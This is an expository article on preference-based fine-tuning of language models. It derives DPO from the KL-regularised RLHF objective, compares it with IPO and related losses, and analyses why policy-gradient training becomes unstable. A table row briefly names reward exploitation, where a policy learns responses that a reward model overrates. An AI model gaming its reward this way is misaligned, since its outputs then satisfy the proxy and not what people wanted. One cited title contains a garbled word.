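# Preference-likelihood objectives and scalar-reward policy gradients in generative model alignment

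## Preference data, reward models and policy gradients

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use these judgements because good behaviour in an assistant is hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise. In two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF), they use the judgements to fit a reward model that scores each output with a single number, then train the generative model to produce high-scoring outputs. Direct methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust the generative model itself to make the recorded judgements likely.

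The two-stage method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward to their choices and trained agents on that reward, without access to the real score. People had to judge less than 1% of the agents' interactions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at scale to build InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" and offered DPO as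 a stable method that optimises the same objective with a simple classification loss. Having the same optimum and being more stable are separate properties, and a method could have either one without the other.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y given a prompt x. This distribution is called a *policy*, written π(y|x), after the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Training starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, and keeps the new policy close to it. The reference policy is usually a model that developers have already trained on example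 answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a rater preferred. The preferred response (the winner) is usually written y_w and the other y_l. Pairs can also come from rankings of more than two responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts.

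The labels are noisy. Labellers in the same project agreed 72.6% of the time, so any account of preference data has to allow for different people answering the same comparison differently.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The *Bradley–Terry model* handles this noise with one assumption. Every response has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

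$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first response has reward 3 and the second has reward 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so about 73 comparisons in 100 should favour the first response. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.881 and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. If every pair had a gap of about 1.6, two independent raters would agree 72.6% of the time under the model.

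The assumption is strong because it gives all raters the same reward function. It also rules out cycles, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cyclic preferences and disagreement between annotators among the ways real data violate the assumption. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) says that the model is not reasonable for data pooled across raters, but uses it for most of its analysis.

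Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model slightly by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is far better. This lowers the predicted preference probability for a reward gap of 1 from 0.731 to 0.708, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model out of the supervised fine-tuned model. They remove the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs one number. They then choose the parameters φ that minimise

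$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the recorded preference pairs. This is logistic regression with a large network inside it. Minimising the loss is the same thing as maximum likelihood, that is, picking the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. If the network gives the preferred response a lead of 1, the pair adds −log 0.731 = 0.313 to the loss. If it puts the preferred response 1 behind, the pair adds 1.313. The pull on the gap is stronger in the second case as well (0.731 against 0.269), so training concentrates on the pairs that the network currently orders wrongly.

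This loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, and neither does adding any quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt. The data therefore identify only reward differences within a prompt, and cannot be used to determine whether a good answer to a maths question deserves a higher reward than a good poem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ by such an f(x) give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the objective described below. Developers fix the free constant by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward so that labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

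The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward affects preference probabilities, so it can be estimated from the data. Doubling every reward would change a probability of 0.731 to 0.881. Raheja and Pochhi's term "scale-free" is therefore too strong. Some developers still rescale the fitted reward. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* sets its variance to 1. Rescaling is harmless as long as one remembers that it also changes the meaning of the penalty weight β, which is discussed next.

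### The KL-regularised objective

With a reward in hand, the two-stage method looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge.

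β is the price of moving away from the reference policy, in units of reward. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the objective as the average of a single adjusted reward, R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and this form makes the price easy to read. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference policy does has 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 taken off its reward. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost untouched.

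A reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and the penalty keeps the policy in that range. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already gives this reason. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adds that the penalty keeps the policy exploring and deters it from collapsing to a single mode, where it would give much the same answer every time. Ahmadian and colleagues note that the text becomes less coherent when developers optimise the reward without any penalty. Since β is part of the objective, changing it changes which policy is best, so saying that two methods have "the same optimum" only makes sense once β, the reward and the reference policy are fixed.

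### The policy gradient

Ordinary training computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. That does not work directly here, because the reward depends on sampled text, and text is discrete: one cannot nudge a word by a small amount. A *policy gradient* gets round this by changing the probabilities of whole responses. For a policy with parameters θ, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big]$$

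The factor ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more probable. Its coefficient sets the size and sign of the step. Training repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that score above the *baseline* b while lowering the probability of those below it.

The baseline is there to reduce noise. Take two sampled responses with rewards 6 and 5. Without a baseline both get a push upwards, of almost equal strength, and only the average over many samples reveals that the first is better. With b = 5.5 one goes up and the other goes down. Subtracting b does not alter the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, which forces ∇ log π to average to zero under the policy. (The same fact disposes of the extra term that would otherwise arise because R itself contains π.)

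A baseline can be as simple as the running average of all past rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues favour the mean reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. This also cancels the arbitrary prompt-dependent constant f(x) exactly, because f(x) appears in every reward for the prompt. A running average over all prompts leaves f(x) in as noise.

Most systems use a more elaborate version of this loop. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which allows several gradient steps on each batch of samples. PPO uses clipping to guard against oversized updates, which can make training collapse. For each token, it takes the ratio of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. PPO also learns its baseline,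 using a *value function* that predicts the reward still to come from a partly written response.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value function, which is typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the same method to train a general-purpose model.

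### Two uses of one likelihood

DPO and two-stage RLHF both apply maximum likelihood to the same preference pairs, normally with the same Bradley–Terry model, so the common description of the choice between them as one between likelihood and reinforcement learning is a little misleading. Two-stage RLHF uses maximum likelihood to fit a reward model, then uses policy gradients to train a policy that scores well under that model. DPO fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood, replacing the reward in the loss above with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

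Swamy and colleagues interpret this geometrically. A direct method goes straight from the data to the policy that makes the data most likely. A two-stage method goes from the data to the best-fitting reward model, works out (in principle) the ideal policy for that reward, and then picks the closest policy that the network can represent. If each of these steps succeeds, there is no obvious reason for the two methods to produce different policies.

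The methods differ in whose responses they train on. The original form of DPO computes gradients only on the responses in the recorded pairs. For the policy-gradient stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy generated the responses and the reward model scored them, so no person judged this extra data. Swamy and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that passing preferences through a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any, and neither can sampling from the policy. If training with a reward model and policy gradients does produce better models, the advantage must therefore come from something other than additional human information, such as how well the reward model generalizes to responses that nobody compared, or an easier search for a good policy.

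## How a preference-likelihood objective is derived

For any reward, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective has an explicit formula. To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fit the policy to preference pairs as one would fit a reward model.

### From the objective to the loss

The derivation begins by maximising the objective over all policies, that is, over every possible probability distribution on responses and not only those that a particular network can represent. For a single prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. Collecting terms turns this into

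$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy. Under π*, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

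This solution is older than DPO. It does not give a training method on its own because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

The next step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*, written r̂(x, y). It differs from r only by β log Z(x), a shift that preference data cannot identify because it is the same for every response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards can be written this way without loss of generality. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, any reward function has exactly one policy whose implicit reward equals it up to a prompt-dependent shift.

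Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model removes the intractable sum. The model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The right-hand side now depends only on π*, the reference policy and β.

Z(x) cancels only when the model compares at least two responses to the same prompt. A model of ratings for single responses, such as a thumbs-up, would still contain Z(x). Z(x) also cancels in rankings of several responses, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the objective for them from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

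Nobody knows π*, but the formula gives the probability of each recorded label for any candidate policy. The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and apply maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

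Computing the objective takes four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its two numbers once and store them. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that this halves peak memory.

β now sets how far the policy must move to account for a preference. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a predicted preference of 73% requires the odds of the winner against the loser to rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, compared with the reference policy. That is less drastic than it looks, since over a response of 100 tokens it comes to a factor of about 1.1 per token.

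### The gradient and the weight on each pair

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)\Big]$$

where g_w is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability under the policy and g_l is the gradient of the other's.

A gradient step moves against this direction, so the bracket on the right pushes the preferred response's probability up and the other's down. The log-probability gradients are the same as in a policy gradient, but the rater's label determines the sign of each push, rather than a score and a baseline.

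The factor in front weights each pair by the probability that the current policy, treated as a Bradley–Terry model, assigns to the opposite label. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.047 when the winner's implicit reward is 3 higher than the loser's, and rises to 0.953 when it is 3 lower. Reward-model fitting weights its pairs in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make a language model degenerate.

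The weight has a drawback when labels are noisy. A pair that the rater mislabelled also gets a large weight, and keeps it for as long as the policy orders the pair correctly.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × e^r | Optimum π* | Implicit reward |
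|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. It gives C more probability than the reference policy does, but keeps a good deal of probability on the other answers. The reference policy has an objective value of 0.7, which is its expected reward. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 1.609, for a total of 0.391. The optimal policy reaches log Z = 1.027.

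Each implicit reward in the last column is the original reward minus 1.027, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. They are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. The logistic function converts these differences into preference probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, the same as under the original rewards.

DPO training would settle here because the gradients from opposing labels cancel on average, although no single pair has a zero gradient. Among 100 comparisons of A and C, about 88 favour C, and each has weight 0.119 at the optimum, for a total push of 10.5 towards C. The other 12 favour A and have weight 0.881 each, for a total push of 10.5 towards A. This balance depends on raters sometimes disagreeing, because if all 100 labels favoured C, no comparison would push towards A.

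B's probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, even though its reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), here 1.027. So a response that wins most of its comparisons can lose probability even when training is working correctly.

### Likelihood of preferences and likelihood of responses

DPO training makes the preference labels more probable, whereas "maximum likelihood" usually describes training that makes the example texts more probable, as supervised fine-tuning does. The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the ratio π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x), compared with the same ratio under the reference policy.

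If the data in the example contained only comparisons of A with C, the loss would be lowest whenever π(C)/π(A) equals 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96. The optimum satisfies this condition, but a policy that gives A 0.05, C 0.148 and B 0.802 also satisfies it and has the same loss. Under this second policy, A and C are both less likely than under the reference policy, and most of the probability has moved to B, which no rater saw. Actual training runs can also lower the probability of preferred responses, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

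In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define "contextual preference accuracy" to measure what the loss trains the policy to do. It is the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, relative to the other response, than the reference policy does. They note that a perfect score would not show that generated responses have improved.

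A perfect score also would not mean that the preferred response is the more probable of the two. If β were 2 in the example, the optimum would be 0.325 for A, 0.322 for B and 0.353 for C, so A would be slightly more likely than B even though raters prefer B 73% of the time. This is the correct solution to the KL-regularised problem, because the KL term keeps the optimum close to the reference policy, which gives A a higher probability than B.

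### Two changes to the loss

The logistic loss always falls when the gap between the implicit rewards widens in the direction of the label. If raters always prefer one of two responses, the best gap is infinite, and the other response's probability goes to zero whatever the value of β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, responded with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

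$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Each pair now has a finite target, 1/(2β), and the loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and all raters prefer the same one, IPO with β = 1 gives that response a probability of 0.622, whereas DPO gives it a probability of 1.

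IPO also changes the policy's objective. Azar and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry reward with a response's win rate, the probability that it beats a response drawn from a comparison distribution μ. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref times exp(win rate/β). They prove that the squared loss on individual labels has this same optimum if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ and μ covers the same responses as the reference policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents IPO as the usual KL-regularised objective with a different reward, taking the reference policy as μ.

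Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, even completely one-sided labels cannot overwhelm the penalty. In the three-response example, using the reference policy as μ gives win rates of 0.355 for A, 0.569 for B and 0.760 for C. With β = 1, the IPO optimum is 0.427 for A, 0.317 for B and 0.256 for C. A therefore stays the most likely response, whereas under DPO C is the most likely by a wide margin. A smaller β would move the IPO policy further, but the same β does not give the same strength of regularisation in the two methods.

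The optimum also depends on which responses people compare, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives this dependence as an explicit function. In this example, drawing A, B and C equally often changes the optimum only slightly, to 0.428, 0.315 and 0.257. DPO's optimum would not change, because these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO still constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, keeping it near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own reference value. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because IPO's target is finite, a pair can have zero loss while the preferred response remains the less likely one, if the reference policy favoured the other response strongly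 enough.

A second change drops the reference policy from inside the logistic function. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts without any reward. It assumes that an ideal language model π* exists and that people prefer responses to which this model gives higher probability, with odds equal to the probability ratio raised to a power γ. Maximum likelihood then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PMLE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\right)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

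The reference policy appears only in the penalty, which can therefore limit the probability of responses outside the recorded pairs. With γ = 1 and no penalty, the loss on the example's preferences is lowest when the policy assigns probabilities of 0.090 to A, 0.245 to B and 0.665 to C. DPO would give the same probabilities if its reference policy weighted all three responses equally. The paper proves that the unpenalised estimate converges to π* under its assumptions.

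Restoring the KL penalty makes DPO less convenient. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it directly requires sampling from the policy during training.

The choice between these losses depends partly on what one thinks a preference label is evidence of. DPO's derivation treats it as evidence of a reward, which the policy should trade off against staying close to the reference policy. *Beyond RLHF* treats it as evidence of the ideal probabilities, so the reference policy is only a helpful starting point.

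### The argument for DPO and its conditions

The case for preferring DPO to two-stage RLHF combines three claims:

- The policy-gradient stage of two-stage RLHF is unstable.
- A preference-likelihood loss needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model, so training on it is stable.
- Both methods have the same optimum.

If all of these claims hold, DPO reaches the same policy without the instability. Rafailov and colleagues make each claim in the original DPO paper, and later work often repeats the argument briefly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with more stable training because it skips both reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, describe the implicit reward as a way to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one.

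Removing sampling removes the noise it brings, but does not automatically make training stable, because a supervised loss can have other problems. For example, when raters are unanimous, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so an optimiser can keep widening the gap indefinitely.

The mathematical claim about the optimum requires *Bradley–Terry preferences*, which the derivation assumes at the substitution step. Wills and colleagues give an exact test for them. For any three responses, the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first must sum to zero. In the example, the log-odds of B against A, C against B and A against C are 1, 1 and −2, so the preferences pass. If raters preferred C to A only 80% of the time, the last figure would be −1.39 and the preferences would fail. No three rewards could reproduce them, even though raters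 would still rank C above B above A on average.

Azar and colleagues show that if some finite reward minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, DPO and two-stage RLHF using that reward have the same optimal policy, even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, however, the shared policy can no longer be interpreted as optimal for a reward that explains what people prefer.

*Realizability* matters because the derivation maximises over all policies, while a network can represent only some of them. DPO needs a network that can represent π*. Two-stage RLHF needs this too, as well as a reward model that can represent the reward. Wills and colleagues cite work by Gopalan and others in which a restricted set of policies cannot express the reward behind the preferences, even when they follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

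The argument needs *coverage* because the comparisons of A with C alone left the probability of B undetermined. Azar and colleagues construct a similar case for IPO, in which people compare only two of three responses, and find that infinitely many policies minimise the loss. People need not compare every pair, however, because under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of A with B and of B with C also determine the gap between A and C.

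Finally, the claim assumes *exact optimisation*, in which DPO training reaches the minimum of its loss and the two-stage method reaches both the best-fitting reward and the best policy for it. Lambert's statement that DPO steps exactly to the solution set by β is true of the minimum when the other conditions hold. Before training reaches the minimum, β does not fix the policy's distance from the reference policy, because the loss has no term that measures the KL divergence. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard guard against overfitting. A run that stops early ends at a policy that depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and the number of steps, and DPO and policy-gradient training have no common formula for that dependence.

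## Where scalar-reward policy gradients become unstable

The case for DPO starts from the claim that policy-gradient training is unstable. People call a run unstable when its reward fluctuates, when it stops improving, when its reward suddenly falls to almost nothing, or when its reward keeps climbing while the responses get worse. These failures have different causes, so removing one cause can leave the others in place.

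| Fault | What goes wrong | Where it lies | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | The estimated gradient differs widely from batch to batch | Gradient estimator | Baselines, more samples |
| Vanishing gradient | Sampled responses score nearly alike, so the gradient is close to zero | Reward and policy together | A better starting policy, different prompts |
| Stale samples | An older policy wrote the responses | Gradient estimator and training schedule | Importance weights, clipping, fresher samples |
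| Training–inference mismatch | Two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights | Software | Matching the programs, corrections to the gradient, smaller steps |
| Reward exploitation | The policy learns responses that the reward model overrates | Learned reward | KL penalty, early stopping, a better reward model |

### Noisy gradients and vanishing gradients

Training estimates the policy gradient from a limited sample of responses. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of a response, and applies to every token in it. If a 1,000-token answer is good because of one step in the middle, the tokens outside that step are reinforced just as strongly. These extra updates cancel over many samples but add noise within a single batch. The gradient of each token's log-probability averages zero given the text before it, so these gradients are uncorrelated across tokens, and the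 variance of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 100 tries, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of success, the true gradient of expected reward is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A single-sample gradient estimate without a baseline is 0.99 one time in 100 and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the true gradient.

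Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces this noise, but when every response in the group gets the same score, the coefficient on each response is zero and the group contributes nothing. In the example, 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

More samples do not always help, because the exact gradient can vanish too. For one prompt, it equals the covariance between the reward and ∇ log π, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

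$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}(R)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y|x)\|^2}$$

The reward variance is measured over the policy's own responses. Suppose the policy gives one excellent response with probability 0.001, and its reward is 2 higher than that of every other response. Raters would prefer it 88% of the time, yet the standard deviation of the reward is only 0.063. The policy can therefore learn very slowly even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. To increase the variance, one can start from a policy that already gives good responses sometimes, or choose prompts on which its responses vary more.

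GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the size of the step but doesn't make it more reliable. Two responses with rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 get coefficients of −1 and +1, the same as rewards of 0 and 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.01 means the higher-scoring response is preferred 50.25% of the time, a difference that is probably well within the reward model's error. DPO avoids the vanishing gradient if the recorded pairs contain the better response, since each pair starts with a weight of 0.5 even if the policy would rarely write either response.

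### Stale samples and importance weights

Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch, or let some machines generate text while others train. In both cases an older policy μ wrote the responses. The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which weights each response by how much more likely it is under the current policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho(y)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big], \qquad \rho(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

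The instability comes from multiplying the ratios of all T tokens. If every token has a ratio of 0.99, a response of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, and contributes almost nothing. If every ratio is 1.01, the weight is about 21,000, and one response can dominate the batch. Errors that vary in sign do much less harm. If the log ratios were independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 1,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.32, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the weight.

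Importance weights remove the bias but increase the variance. They average to one under μ, but a few very large weights can account for most of that average. Suppose the per-token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of the weight is then about 11 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 4,000. At 1,000 tokens, 100 weighted responses give an estimate about as precise as eight responses from the current policy would.

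*Truncated importance sampling* replaces ρ with the smaller of ρ and a cap, such as 2. *Masked importance sampling* drops the token or response when ρ exceeds the cap. Both limit the variance but bring back some bias, because samples with ratios above the cap no longer get their full weight. Many systems also apply the ratio to each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios together. This corrects for the choice of each token, but the preceding text still comes from the old policy.

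PPO's clipping is also meant to stop the new policy from moving too far from the old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping measures this distance badly. The theory behind PPO limits the total probability that moves between tokens, whereas clipping depends only on the ratio of new to old probability for the sampled token. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 0.01 of probability has moved. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 0.19 of probability has moved, but the ratio is 0.808 and stays inside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2.

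The DPPO method instead uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, learned competition maths faster with DPPO than with GRPO. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 also sped up training. So ordinary clipping blocks useful updates to low-probability tokens while still allowing some large changes to high-probability ones.

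### One set of weights, two programs

The importance ratio of a response may differ from one even when the current policy has just generated that response. Large systems generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients in a separate training framework. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precisions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where rounding makes (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equal 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equal 2. As a result, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, a discrepancy called the training–inference mismatch.

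Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, explain why rare tokens are the most exposed. If rounding changes each of the network's raw token scores by at most a small ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p). This limit is nearly zero for a token the model is almost sure of and close to 2ε for a rare one. Errors on the rare tokens that the inference engine draws also tend to be overestimates, because the engine is more likely to draw a rare token when it overestimates that token's probability. Errors with the same sign add up over a long response, as in the example of 0.99. Li and colleagues propose excluding tokens less than about two millionths as likely as the top one, which slightly changes the objective.

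*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests how much the mismatch matters by removing it. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that shares its model code with the training framework and fixes the order of additions, so the two compute identical probabilities. They compared VeXact with vLLM under REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that takes one step per batch, so no stale samples entered the comparison.

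The largest test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems with automatically checked answers. With vLLM, the reward rose at first but fell after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on the 2024 AIME, a school maths competition. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the AIME. Since the two runs differed only in the inference engine, the mismatch alone was enough to ruin training.

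A second set of runs trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which takes several steps per batch and so needs the old policy's probabilities for its ratios. The reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the researchers tried two common ways of getting the old probabilities:

- The trainer recomputed them. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665.
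- The trainer took them directly from vLLM. The reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse completely.

The comparison gave the same overall result with two other random seeds. In the runs with recomputed probabilities, KL divergence estimates, a common warning sign, looked normal for the first 700 steps even though the reward was already falling.

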